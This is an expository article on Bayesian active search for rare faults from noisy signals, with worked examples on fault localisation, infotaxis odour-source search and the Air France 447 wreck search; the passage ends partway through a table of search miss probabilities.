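# Active search for rare failures from noisy signals in AI monitoring and debugging

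## What it means to search for a rare fault from noisy signals

Active search for rare failures is a family of methods for finding a fault that seldom shows itself. The searcher chooses each observation for what it is likely to reveal, instead of taking observations as they come. The methods grew out of Bayesian statistics, information theory and the theory of experimental design, and people have used them to look for sunken aircraft, intermittent software bugs and dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In AI monitoring and debugging, the fault may be an input that makes a language model produce harmful output, or a defect in a long chain of model calls and software tools. Most observations show no trace of the fault. The signals are also unreliable, because a test can miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist.

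### One faulty component among 100

Suppose a computing service runs on 100 components, and exactly one is faulty and corrupts an answer about once in 100,000 requests. The *fault* is the hidden cause, here the bad component, and a *failure* is a visible bad outcome, here a corrupted answer. An engineer looking for the fault starts from a *hypothesis space*, the list of places where it could be, which here is the 100 components. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to each place before testing anything. If she has no reason to suspect one component more than another, each gets 1%.

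She also has a diagnostic that raises an alarm 90% of the time on the faulty component (its *detection probability*) and 5% of the time on a healthy one (its *false-alarm rate*). These two numbers make up her *observation model*, the assumed probability of each possible signal given where the fault is and what she tests. The numbers could be wrong, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) warns that active methods are especially sensitive to a mismatch between model and world (*misspecification*), because the searcher uses the same model to choose which data to gather and to interpret them.

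Bayes' rule turns a signal into new probabilities. For a hypothesis h and a signal y,

P(h | y) = P(y | h) × P(h) / P(y).

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of h after the observation. Suppose the engineer tests component 17 and gets an alarm. The chance that the component is faulty and the alarm sounds is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance that it is healthy and the alarm sounds is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Alarms therefore occur in 5.85% of such tests, and the posterior probability that component 17 is faulty is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%. The component is still probably healthy, even though the test catches 90% of faults.

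The low figure comes from the base rate. Healthy components outnumber the faulty one 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If the engineer runs the diagnostic once on every component, she should expect about six alarms, five of them false. If the fault were hiding among 100,000 components, the same alarm would raise the probability that the tested component is faulty from 0.001% to about 0.018%.

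Repeating the test helps, provided its errors are independent from one run to the next. A second alarm on component 17 raises the probability that it is faulty to about 77%, and a third raises it to 98%. But if the false alarm has a lasting cause, such as a component that runs hot but works well, the alarm would sound again anyway, so she learns nothing from the second one.

### The cost of waiting for failures

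The engineer could watch requests without using the diagnostic. If each request fails independently with probability p, then n requests in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. She can rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence once that probability falls to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this takes about 3/p requests without a failure. For p = 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 requests, which would take a person 5,000 hours to check at one minute per answer.

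Medical statisticians call this arithmetic the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no complications. If n operations have all been free of complications, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the complication rate is 3/n, so a surgeon with 100 such operations has not excluded a rate of 3%.

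*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using such an upper 95% bound as a cautious estimate of the rate can backfire in a later prediction or decision. The paper recommends stating a prior that includes whatever is known and using the whole posterior in later calculations.

A clean run also doesn't help locate the fault. If she waits for a failure instead, she waits 100,000 requests on average, and the corrupted answer may not show which component is at fault if all 100 contributed to it. Passive sampling is a reasonable way to bound a failure rate when samples are easy to collect and checking is automatic, but it is a very poor way to find the cause of a failure this rare.

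### Expected information gain

To compare possible tests before running any of them, the engineer needs a measure of how uncertain she is. The usual one is Shannon's *entropy*,

H = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h),

summed over the hypothesis space and counted in bits. For 100 equally likely components it is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. There is a concrete way to read this number. In a game of twenty questions, as Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, recall, the best strategy needs on average between H and H + 1 yes/no questions, so here somewhere between 6.64 and 7.64 truthful answers would pin down the fault. Lies cost extra. If up to k of the answers may be false, they show that the best strategy needs roughly k times a further term, which for 100 equally likely options works out at about 2.7 more questions per permitted lie.

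The *expected information gain* of a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the test, where the average runs over the possible results, each weighted by its predicted probability:

EIG(test) = H(fault) − Σ P(y) H(fault | y).

The engineer can compute it in advance because her prior and observation model already supply every term. The same quantity has a second form,

EIG(test) = H(signal) − Σ P(h) H(signal | h),

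which is the uncertainty about the signal minus the part that would remain even if she knew where the fault was. Information theorists call it the mutual information between the fault and the signal, and the symmetry is handy, since it is often easier to reason about a two-valued signal than about 100 hypotheses.

The second form also explains why a question can have an unpredictable answer and still be uninformative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to let a language model choose its own questions in a game where the model has to guess a famous person. In the paper's made-up but realistic example, the answer to "Is this person European?" carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which only 0.17 would remain if the model knew who the person was, so the question is expected to provide 0.80 bits of information about the person's identity. Whether the person prefers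 thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of those would remain if the model knew who the person was, so asking is expected to provide only 0.01 bits. Choosing questions this way raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions.

Lindley (1956) derived the measure from Shannon's work in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. The standard review, *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995), places it within a general decision theory of experiments. It is still the usual objective, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from it. Practitioners were slow to adopt Bayesian design. Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one true case study in which anyone had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a real experiment before running it. Almost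 three decades later, Rainforth and colleagues still call the uptake modest and mainly blame the amount of computation required. When measurements are continuous, estimating the gain of even one candidate test means running one simulation inside another. The 100-component problem avoids this because it has only two possible signals and 100 hypotheses, so the sums are short enough for a spreadsheet.

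### Testing one component or half of them

When a single component is tested, an alarm would reduce the entropy from 6.64 bits to 6.23, but alarms occur only 5.85% of the time. The other 94% of the time there is no alarm, and the entropy falls only to 6.63. Weighted by their probabilities, these two reductions give an expected gain of about 0.033 bits. The second form of the definition gives the same result, since the signal carries 0.321 bits of uncertainty and 0.288 of them are the diagnostic's own noise, which leaves 0.033.

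Now suppose she can test 50 components together with the same error rates, perhaps by sending known requests through all of them and checking the combined output. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the fault is among the 50 and 0.05 if it is not, so it sounds 47.5% of the time overall. If it sounds, the probability that the fault is in the tested half rises to 95%, and if it stays silent, that probability falls to about 10%. The expected gain is about 0.62 bits, nearly nineteen times the gain from testing a single component.

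| Test | Alarm if fault is included | Alarm if it is not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.033 bits |
| 50 components pooled, same error rates | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 bits |
| 50 separate diagnostics, alarm if any one sounds | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.024 bits |

At 0.62 bits per test, any plan needs at least about eleven tests on average to gather 6.64 bits. The gap between testing one component and testing a pool grows much wider when faults are rarer. When the fault is very unlikely to be in the tested component, a test of that component alone yields roughly 3.4 bits multiplied by the probability that the fault is there. Among 100,000 components, that is about 0.00003 bits. Testing a pool of half of them still yields 0.62 bits, so gathering the 16.6 bits needed takes at least 27 tests on average.

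After the first few results, the engineer should choose each pool by the total posterior probability of its components rather than by their number. When misses and false alarms are equally likely, the best pool holds exactly half the posterior probability. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) calls this policy probabilistic bisection. With her unequal error rates, the best first pool has 49 components rather than 50, a negligible difference.

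The weak point is the assumption that pooling doesn't change the error rates. In the last row of the table, the "pooled test" is really 50 separate diagnostics that share one alarm. Their false positives accumulate, so the alarm goes off 92% of the time even when all 50 components are healthy, and the expected gain drops to 0.024 bits, less than the engineer would get from testing one component. Pooling can also lower the detection probability if the 49 healthy components dilute the faulty one's signal. So she has to measure the pooled test's error rates before she relies on it.

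Multiple faults complicate the search further because each hypothesis is then a set of components. *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014) studies a version of this problem in which each answer is the exact number of targets in the pool. Choosing each pool based on earlier answers reduced entropy the most, but a list of pools fixed in advance was easier to carry out. The analysis assumes noiseless answers and leaves noisy ones to future work.

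### Four aims that call for different tests

So far the engineer has wanted to know which component is faulty. Lindley had this kind of aim in mind, since his abstract describes experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. People who search for faults often want something else, and Chaloner and Verdinelli insist that the measure of a good experiment must reflect the reason for running it. At least four aims are common.

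Expected information gain directly serves only one goal, identifying the fault. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) formalizes this goal as finding the true hypothesis at the least total cost of tests. Pooled tests work well here because it doesn't matter whether any particular test touches the fault.

The test that yields the most information may not be the one that finds the fault soonest. Suppose component 17 has a 40% probability of being the faulty one, with the other 60% spread thinly over the rest, and a technician can open any one component and see for certain whether it is bad. A perfect pooled test that splits the probability in half would yield 1 bit, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from opening component 17. But opening component 17 has a 40% chance of ending the search immediately, which the pooled test cannot do. If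 the service is losing money every minute, the technician may be right to open it.

A team may also want to collect as many failures as possible, for instance to train a filter on them or to see how they vary. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) calls this active search and scores a set of queries by the number of targets found. With one query left, the right choice is the item most likely to be a target, even if the searcher is already nearly sure of it and would learn almost nothing from the answer.

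Someone deciding whether the service is fit to release needs an estimate of its failure rate. Garnett and colleagues study a closely related task, which they call active surveying: estimating what share of a collection belongs to a given class. They measure success by how little variance remains in the estimated total. They point out that a searcher can do very well at either task and still have a model that is wrong about large parts of the domain.

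The last two aims are easy to confuse. If the engineer examines 1,000 requests because they look risky and finds 40 failures, the 4% is the failure rate among the requests she selected and is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic. To estimate the true rate, she has to know how much more likely she was to pick each request than ordinary use was to produce it, and give less weight to the requests she was more likely to pick. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

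### Why searchers plan one step ahead

Whatever the engineer's aim, there is in principle a best plan that specifies the next test for every possible history of results, but it is hard to find. To value the first test properly, she must consider each result it might give, the best second test after each of those results, and so on through the later tests. Garnett and colleagues put the running time for looking ℓ steps ahead among n items on the order of (2n)^ℓ. For 100 components tested one at a time, that is 40,000 for two steps and 320 billion for five. If she can test any pool of components together, she has about 10^30 candidates for the first test alone.

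Better algorithms do not remove the difficulty in general. Golovin and colleagues cite a proof that, even with noise-free tests, it is NP-hard to find a plan whose amount of testing is guaranteed to be within less than a logarithmic factor of the minimum, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) proves a stronger result for collecting targets. If a polynomial-time policy can learn about the items only by querying their probabilities, it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best expected number of targets. The proof constructs a problem in which a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets. An optimal policy would search the hidden set first, but a polynomial-time policy will almost surely never find any hint of that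 set.

In practice, most searchers use a *greedy strategy*. They compute the expected gain of each test, run the best one, update the posterior with Bayes' rule, and repeat. When tests require different amounts of resources, they divide each test's expected gain by the resources it requires. The guarantees for greedy strategies depend on conditions that noisy tests can violate.

A greedy searcher can find fewer targets than one that plans ahead, as a three-item example from Garnett and colleagues shows. Two of the items are linked, with a probability of 0.30 that both are targets and 0.70 that neither is. The third is independent and has a probability of 0.35 of being a target. The searcher has two queries to find as many targets as possible. The greedy searcher tries the independent item first and then one of the pair, for an expected 0.65 targets. A searcher who looks two steps ahead starts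 with one of the pair. If it is a target, she queries the other linked item, and if not, she tries the independent one, for an expected 0.845 targets. Garnett and colleagues prove that with larger groups, a policy that looks fewer steps ahead can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) describes a similar tradeoff, in which the one-step policy takes very little compute but doesn't account for exploratory queries that help only later.

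Whether greedy choice loses anything depends a good deal on which questions the searcher may ask. *Twenty questions with noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) studies a searcher who may ask whether the target lies in any set she chooses, and who gets a noisy answer. The paper proves that the greedy rule, always choosing the question with the largest expected fall in entropy, is then optimal over the whole search, however many questions remain. The engineer, who can choose her pools freely, is close to that situation. For cases where greedy choices fall short, Rainforth and colleagues describe a newer alternative, training a neural network on simulated experiments before the real search so that it learns to plan further ahead. This method has beaten greedy choice in several studies, but it needs a simulator that resembles the real system.

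Most real searchers have less freedom than the engineer. For example, a robot can trace a smell through turbulent air using infotaxis, a greedy strategy based on expected information gain. The robot can only sniff where it is, and each step also determines where it can sniff next.

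## Finding an odour source in turbulent air

A bacterium in still water can find food by swimming towards higher concentrations of the chemicals the food gives off. This is called chemotaxis, and it works because the concentration rises smoothly all the way to the source. Turbulence instead breaks an odour into patches with clean air between them, so a moth or a robot some distance downwind smells nothing most of the time and gets a brief *hit* when a patch blows past. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* that tens of seconds can pass without a hit at a point tens of metres from the source.

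Following an odour gradient requires a searcher to average the signal until it can tell which of two neighbouring points has the stronger smell. This can take an enormous amount of time because the average concentration may fall exponentially with distance from the source. In *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients*, Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman (2007) proposed a rule called *infotaxis* that doesn't need a gradient. The searcher keeps a probability map of where the source might be and always makes the move it expects to provide the most information about that location. One use they had in mind was robots that track drugs, explosives, mines and chemical leaks.

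### Learning from hits and from silence

The searcher moves on a grid, and its hypothesis space is the set of cells where the source could be. Its observation model comes from the physics of spreading odour. The source emits detectable particles, which stand for patches of odour, at a rate R. Each particle lasts for a time τ on average and spreads with diffusivity D. Without wind, in three dimensions, a searcher of size a at distance d from the source gets hits at an average rate of

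rate(d) = (aR / d) × e^(−d/λ), where λ = √(Dτ).

The length λ is roughly how far a particle travels before it disappears, and hits quickly become rare beyond that distance. Wind adds a factor that makes hits far more common downwind of the source than upwind.

Vergassola and colleagues assume that hits are independent of one another, so their number in a time step follows a Poisson distribution. If the searcher expects μ hits, the chance of exactly k is μ^k e^(−μ) / k!, and the chance of silence is e^(−μ). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior. For a searcher that has followed a path r(t) and had n hits at times t₁ to tₙ, the probability that the source is at x is proportional to

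exp(−∫ rate(r(t) | x) dt) × rate(r(t₁) | x) × … × rate(r(tₙ) | x).

The exponential accounts for the periods without hits along the path, and each remaining factor accounts for one hit. The searcher also gives zero probability to every cell it has visited without finding the source. Because the expression is a product, the searcher can update its map one step at a time without storing the path.

Steps without a hit can be strong evidence about where the source is. Suppose only two possible locations remain, each with a probability of 50%. The searcher expects 2 hits per step if the source is in the nearer one and 0.1 if it is in the farther one. A single hit in the next step raises the probability of the nearer location to 75%. Two steps without a hit then lower it to 6%, because silence is very unlikely so close to a source. If the searcher had been somewhere it expected almost no hits from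 either location, the same silence would barely have changed the probabilities.

### Computing the value of a move

Before each step, the searcher computes the expected change in entropy for every available move:

ΔH(r → r′) = −P(r′) × H + (1 − P(r′)) × [ρ₀ΔH₀ + ρ₁ΔH₁ + ρ₂ΔH₂ + …].

Here r is the searcher's present cell and r′ is the cell it is considering, which may be r itself if it stands still. H is the entropy of the current posterior, and P(r′) is the posterior probability that the source is in r′. The symbol ρₖ is the probability of getting k hits at r′ during the next step, and ΔHₖ is the change in entropy if the source isn't there and k hits arrive. To get ρₖ, the searcher averages the hit rate at r′ over all possible source locations, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and puts that average into the Poisson formula. It then takes the move with the largest expected fall in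 entropy.

The first term accounts for the chance of finding the source at r′, which would reduce the entropy to zero. It favours cells that probably contain the source. The second accounts for what the searcher would learn from hits or the absence of hits if the source were elsewhere, so it favours informative cells.

The balance between the two terms shifts automatically during the search. On a grid of 512 by 512 equally likely cells, the entropy is 18 bits, but each cell has only a 1 in 262,144 chance of holding the source. The first term is then about 0.00007 bits, so the move depends almost entirely on the second. Once only eight equally likely cells remain, the entropy is 3 bits and the first term is 0.375 bits for a step into one of them. Vergassola and colleagues also expected the second term to lead the searcher toward the source, because hits are more frequent near it and information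 therefore accumulates faster there.

### The simulations of 2007

Vergassola and colleagues tested the rule on a grid of that size, with a typical particle travelling about 50 cells in its lifetime. Without wind, the searcher first spiralled outwards from its starting point, then turned towards the source as hits came in. With wind, it alternately moved upwind and swept from side to side, much as moths do. They warned that similar paths don't imply moths make the same calculations.

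The average search time grew in proportion to the initial distance when that distance was large. Averaging out the noise to find a slope in odour concentration would have taken exponentially longer as the distance increased. Vergassola and colleagues also reported that very long searches were rare, with a probability that fell exponentially with search time. For a random walker, it would have fallen only as one over the square of the search time.

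Vergassola and colleagues then replaced the simulated odour with measurements of dye in a turbulent water jet. They counted a hit when the dye concentration at the searcher's position exceeded about five times the average. Real dye travels in coherent patches, so one hit makes another more likely, and the searcher wasted time spiralling around places where it had met a patch. It still found the source, but took about twice as long as it would have if the hits had been independent. From this and other simulations, they concluded that infotaxis is robust to errors in the searcher's model of the flow. Later experiments narrowed this claim considerably.

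### How reliable infotaxis is

Loisy and Eloy (2022) were the first to measure infotaxis systematically, in *Searching for a source without gradients*. They ran it in one to four dimensions over a wide range of source strengths and dispersal lengths. They tested it without wind, which is the hardest case, and gave the searcher a correct observation model. Each search began with a hit and ended when the searcher stepped into the source's cell.

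In almost all settings, fewer than 0.1% of infotaxis searches failed to find the source. Four simpler rules did far worse, typically failing in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%. One always steps into the neighbouring cell most likely to contain the source, and it goes astray when hits are few. The other three would be optimal if the searcher knew where the source was. For example, one reduces the expected distance to the source as much as possible at each step. These three get caught in loops, because a hit gives no direction and the probability map is often symmetrical around the searcher. *Policy heterogeneity improves collective olfactory search in 3-D turbulence* (2025) adds that the distance rule is prone to fail in turbulence because it ignores how misleading a hit can be.

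Loisy and Eloy found that searches lasting many times the average are more common than the 2007 paper suggested. They calculated the distribution of search times out to about ten standard deviations and found that its tail falls more slowly than an exponential, though faster than any power law. In two dimensions, the standard deviation of the search time was between 0.7 and 1.9 times the mean.

The exceptions to the low failure rate occurred when the source was strong and the dispersal length short. The hits then carried so much information that the searcher could identify the source's exact cell from a distance. This brought its entropy to zero, and since no move could reduce it further, the rule no longer favoured moving towards the source. Loisy and Eloy regard this as a marginal problem that is easy to fix by telling the searcher to go to the source once it knows the location. The fix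 is easy, but it is needed because infotaxis minimizes uncertainty about where the source is, while the task was to reach it.

### Why lower entropy need not mean a shorter search

Entropy depends on the probabilities in the map but not on the distances. Suppose a searcher on a line knows that the source is one step to its left or right, with equal probability. The entropy is 1 bit, and the searcher needs two steps on average, one if it guesses correctly and three if it doesn't. If the source is instead 100 steps to the left or right, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the searcher needs 200 steps on average if no hits arrive on the way.

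Vergassola and colleagues supported reducing entropy by showing that a lower bound on the expected search time rises exponentially with entropy. Loisy and Eloy point out that the bound holds only if the searcher gets no further cues, because its derivation treats the probability map as fixed. They think the success of infotaxis is better explained by the shape of the best achievable search time as a function of the posterior. This function is concave, so learning something cannot, on average, increase the expected remaining time. Like entropy, it is lowest where the searcher is certain of the location. Minimising either quantity therefore tends to lead to similar moves, though the best move is not always the same.

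Planning further ahead doesn't remove the disagreement. Loisy and Eloy had the searcher maximize its expected information gain over several steps instead of one. In two dimensions, this shortened the search by 3% in the smallest problem and 11% in a larger one. In one test, planning five steps ahead was worse than planning one.

They got more from changing the quantity that the searcher minimizes. Their *space-aware infotaxis* still looks only one step ahead, but it scores each possible outcome by

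J = log₂(D + 2^(H−1) − ½),

where D is now the expected number of grid steps to the source and H is the entropy. The terms after D estimate the cost of uncertainty. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally likely cells, and a searcher that could jump freely between them, checking one per step, would need 2^(H−1) − ½ steps on average. The sum is a crude estimate of the remaining search time. For the two cases on the line it gives 1.5 and 100.5 steps, where the true averages are 2 and 200, but it does tell them apart.

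Space-aware infotaxis cut the average search time by 10–50% in one dimension, 5–15% in two and 2–3% in three. It was unreliable with very weak sources, where a searcher that had gone a long time without hits could return to the middle of the grid and stay there. Loisy and Eloy recommend an exhaustive spiral in that case.

To see how much room for improvement remained, they trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to estimate the remaining search time. Computing the best policy exactly is infeasible, since even a 10 by 10 grid allows more possible probability maps over 100 steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The learned policies beat infotaxis by 20–50% in one dimension and 5–15% in two, almost the same gains as the simple formula. A later benchmark, *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (Loisy and Heinonen, 2023), found such networks competitive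 with standard solvers and especially useful for producing policies light enough to run on a robot.

### Moving while nothing happens

Hits are so rare that a good searcher mostly needs to know how to move without them. In *Optimal trajectories for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2024) studied such searches using hit probabilities from a detailed simulation of turbulence. They found that at any moment in an unfinished search, there was a chance of about one half or more that the searcher had had no hits since the one that started the search.

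In a strong wind, their near-optimal searcher responds to this silence by zigzagging slowly upwind, then after a certain time returns downwind to where it started. The first hit showed that the source probably lies within a narrow cone upwind, so the searcher sweeps that cone from side to side, nearest parts first, and crosses off what it has covered. As it moves upwind, the remaining cells ahead become less likely to contain the source. Eventually they are no more likely to contain it than the cells just outside the cone near the starting point, and continuing upwind no longer has any advantage. Infotaxis also zigzags, but it essentially never makes the return trip.

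Heinonen and colleagues used the zigzag to derive how often very long searches occur in a strong wind. The probability of a search time T falls roughly as e^(−k√T), where k is a constant that depends on the flow and the searcher. The time therefore has to quadruple to square the probability, whereas doubling it would be enough with an ordinary exponential. This slow decay is consistent with the slow tails that Loisy and Eloy had found in still air.

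### When the searcher's model is wrong

In most of these experiments the searcher knew the true hit rates. Duque Rodríguez, Gómez-Ullate and Mejía-Monasterio (2014), in *Limits on the performance of Infotaxis under inaccurate modelling of the environment*, gave it wrong ones. They used a grid of 100 by 100 cells and let the searcher stop when its entropy fell below 0.0001, so it could declare the source found from a distance. A search failed if the searcher became certain of the wrong location or ran out of time before becoming certain of any location. With correct parameters, every search succeeded.

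One set of experiments varied the emission rate that the searcher assumed. The researchers considered this parameter the hardest to get right in practice, because instruments can measure wind and diffusivity, but the amount of odour a source gives off may depend on a factor such as how sick a plant is. Infotaxis remained workable when the assumed rate was between about 0.5 and 2.5 times the true one. This range was about the same for a weak source and for one ten times as strong.

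If the assumed rate is too low, the searcher gets more hits than its model predicts and infers that the source is close. It circles nearby and becomes highly confident in the wrong cell. If the assumed rate is too high, the searcher gets fewer hits than a nearby source should produce, so the probability piles up at the edges of the grid, often in a corner. The searcher goes to that corner, finds nothing, and the probability shifts to another corner. Eventually the searcher stops moving and stays in place until time runs out.

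The second failure is easier to detect, because a searcher that never becomes certain can report that it has found nothing. In the first, the low entropy is indistinguishable from that of a successful search. The damage depends on the stopping rule. A searcher that must reach the source before it stops could discover its mistake when it arrives at the wrong cell, but one that reports a location from a distance would not.

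When the searcher overestimated the dispersal length λ, it succeeded nearly every time and took about as long as with the correct value. Underestimating λ sharply reduced the success rate, and all the failures were confident wrong answers. Duque Rodríguez and colleagues therefore advise overestimating λ when in doubt, though they add that the searcher's starting position may have hidden some of the delay an overestimate would otherwise cause.

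A wrong model can also reverse the ranking of search rules. Heinonen and colleagues (2022) computed a near-optimal policy for a searcher in wind and compared it with simpler rules, first with a correct model and then in air that was either more turbulent or less turbulent than the searcher assumed. The table gives the average number of steps each rule took beyond the shortest path, starting 49 steps from the source. Thompson sampling, in the fourth row, picks a possible source location at random from the posterior, walks towards it for ten steps, then picks again. The rule in the last row takes the step that would be best on average if the searcher were about to learn the source's location.

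| Rule | Correct model | More turbulent than assumed | Less turbulent than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal policy | 39.1 | 349.1 | 91.2 |
| Space-aware infotaxis | 43.8 | 179.4 | 79.6 |
| Infotaxis | 75.5 | 174.5 | 120.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.0 | 262.1 | 105.2 |
| Best step if location were known | 97.9 | 1,852.1 | 231.4 |

When the model was correct, infotaxis took nearly twice as many extra steps as the near-optimal policy. When the air was more turbulent than the model assumed, infotaxis took half as many extra steps as that policy and was the best of the five. Space-aware infotaxis came first or second in every column, so it is the safest choice here for someone who doesn't know in which direction the model is wrong.

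### Correlated hits in realistic turbulence

All these rules treat hits as independent, although the dye experiment had already shown that real hits are not. *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2025) tested searchers that ignore this in simulated turbulence, where one hit often follows another because both come from the same patch. For a searcher that stands still, the paper's upper bound on the time needed to estimate the source's position grows by a factor of (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between successive observations. A correlation of 0.5 triples the bound, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 19.

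For moving searchers, the result depended on the wind. In a strong wind, the near-optimal policy still generally beat the whole family of space-aware rules, even though it was computed for independent hits. Correlations sometimes even shortened the search, apparently because the odour formed a long coherent plume and the second hit tended to come near the plume's centreline. Without wind, the correlations were strongest, and the space-aware family did better at all five correlation strengths tested in the simulated flow. In three of those cases, its best member was plain infotaxis, which gives no weight to distance. Heinonen and colleagues' interpretation is that when the observation model is far from the truth, the posterior deserves less trust, and a policy that acts on it boldly does worse.

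Searchers did best with about one observation per move. Those that sampled more often treated repeated hits from the same patch of odour as independent evidence, and their posteriors could develop a sharp early peak in the wrong place. Some then travelled to regions with almost no odour and got trapped there, so the failure rate rose. When the researchers drew the observations independently, more frequent sampling always helped.

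A searcher can allow for part of the problem by using the probability of a hit given whether the previous observation was a hit. This typically improved the near-optimal policy by 5–15%, but in a few cases made it worse because the larger problem was harder to solve. Without wind, the improved policy still did worse than space-aware infotaxis. Distance remains a difficulty even with several sensors. *Noise enhances odor source localization* (2026) simulates an agent with a cluster of sensors in a turbulent channel, and the agent performs worse farther from the source.

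### Chasing a source that moves

A predator following its prey has to find a moving source. *Olfactory pursuit* (Carbone, Piro and colleagues, 2026) extends infotaxis to this case by having the searcher keep probabilities for the target's velocity as well as its position. In the paper's first model, the target moves on a 51 by 51 grid at the same speed as the searcher and turns at random intervals. The searcher knows how often the target turns on average.

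When the target turned often, it stayed near its starting point, and infotaxis was close to the best computed policy. When the target kept going in one direction for a long time, infotaxis did no better than a random walk that ignored the odour. A searcher that seeks only information can keep following the trail and learning more about where the target is without ever moving to intercept it.

Carbone and colleagues fixed this by giving each move two scores. The first is the entropy expected to remain after the move. The second is how good the move would be for catching the target if the searcher knew the target's position and velocity, averaged over the posterior. For persistent targets, the best mixture put 90% of the weight on catching and 10% on entropy, and it improved on infotaxis by about 70%. Removing the entropy score made the search slower.

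In a second, more realistic model, the target moved continuously and left a trail of odour, while the searcher used an approximate model of both the target's motion and the odour. The mixed rule was still about 25% better than infotaxis for targets that turned fairly often. For targets that rarely turned, the performance of both rules dropped towards that of random search. The searcher's grid-based model could not represent a long straight run, so the searcher kept expecting the target to turn even when it never did.

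## Finding the wreck of Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck. They mostly found nothing, and they had to decide how much each failed search should lower the probability that the wreck was in the area they had searched.

The aircraft sent its position by satellite every ten minutes. The last report came at 02:10 UTC, and its other automatic messages stopped about four minutes later. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, calculated from these times that the plane had come down within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of its last known position. According to the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), this circle covered more than 17,000 square kilometres of rugged, poorly mapped seabed.

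### Three failed underwater searches

Aircraft and ships found the first debris on 6 June, after it had drifted for more than five days. The plane's two flight recorders each carried a beacon designed to emit sound pulses under water for at least 30 days. From 10 June to 10 July, two ships towed listening devices deep under water while a French nuclear submarine listened elsewhere. Together with a research ship, they covered about 22,000 square kilometres, some of it outside the circle, and detected neither beacon.

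After the beacons' batteries ran out, the BEA turned to side-scan sonar, which builds an image of the seabed from echoes. In August 2009 a ship towed a sonar over 1,230 square kilometres that the acoustic search had not had time to reach, south of the last known position, and found nothing.

For the 2010 search, the BEA asked a group of oceanographers to work out where the bodies and debris had drifted from. They ran the drift backwards using several estimates of the currents, discarded trajectories they considered outliers, and combined the rest into a rectangle north and west of the last known position, which they gave a 95% probability of containing the wreck. In April and May, sonar teams searched the rectangle and then areas beyond it, nearly 6,300 square kilometres in all, without success. They also spent six days searching an area where the French Navy had reported what seemed to be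 beacon signals in the submarine's old recordings, but the wreck turned out to be 40 nautical miles from there.

The 95% figure was far too high. In 2009, drift models had differed by about 100 km after five days of drift, more than the radius of the circle. The French Navy released nine buoys in the area in June 2010, and the tracks of the eight that worked showed currents so turbulent that drift was very hard to predict.

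### Building a map from three scenarios

In July 2010 the BEA asked Metron, an American company that plans searches, to turn all the evidence into a probability map. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they built it. Their prior combined three scenarios:

- The uniform scenario, D₁, spread the probability evenly over the circle.
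- The accident scenario, D₂, used nine earlier crashes in which airliners had lost control at cruising height. All had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The team represented this with a bell-shaped distribution around the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in each direction.
- The drift scenario, D₃, ran the drift of recovered bodies backwards hour by hour, with random errors added to the winds and currents. The result spread far beyond the circle, so the team cut it off at the edge.

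After talking to BEA analysts, they chose the weights by judgement:

P = 0.35 D₁ + 0.35 D₂ + 0.30 D₃.

The accident data greatly raised the probability near the centre. The wreck was found 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, and at that distance D₂ gives about nine times as much probability per square mile as D₁.

Stone and colleagues later thought it would have been better to treat the drift as evidence and multiply the average of D₁ and D₂ by D₃ at each point. A weighted sum suits competing explanations of which only one is true, but the bodies drifted whatever had caused the crash. With multiplication, a location would have needed support from both the flight data and the drift to score highly. In the weighted sum, 30% of the probability followed the drift calculation even where the flight data made a crash unlikely.

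### How much each failed search counted

The team drew 75,000 possible wreck locations from the prior and gave them equal weights. For each failed search, they applied Bayes' rule by multiplying every location's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

| Failed search | Probability of missing a wreck in the searched area |
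|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships, 1–6 June 2009 | 0.7 + 0.3q, where q depends on the location |
| Acoustic search, June–July 2009 | 0.23 for each pass within 1,730 m |
| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.1 |
| Sonar, April–May 2010 | 0.1 |

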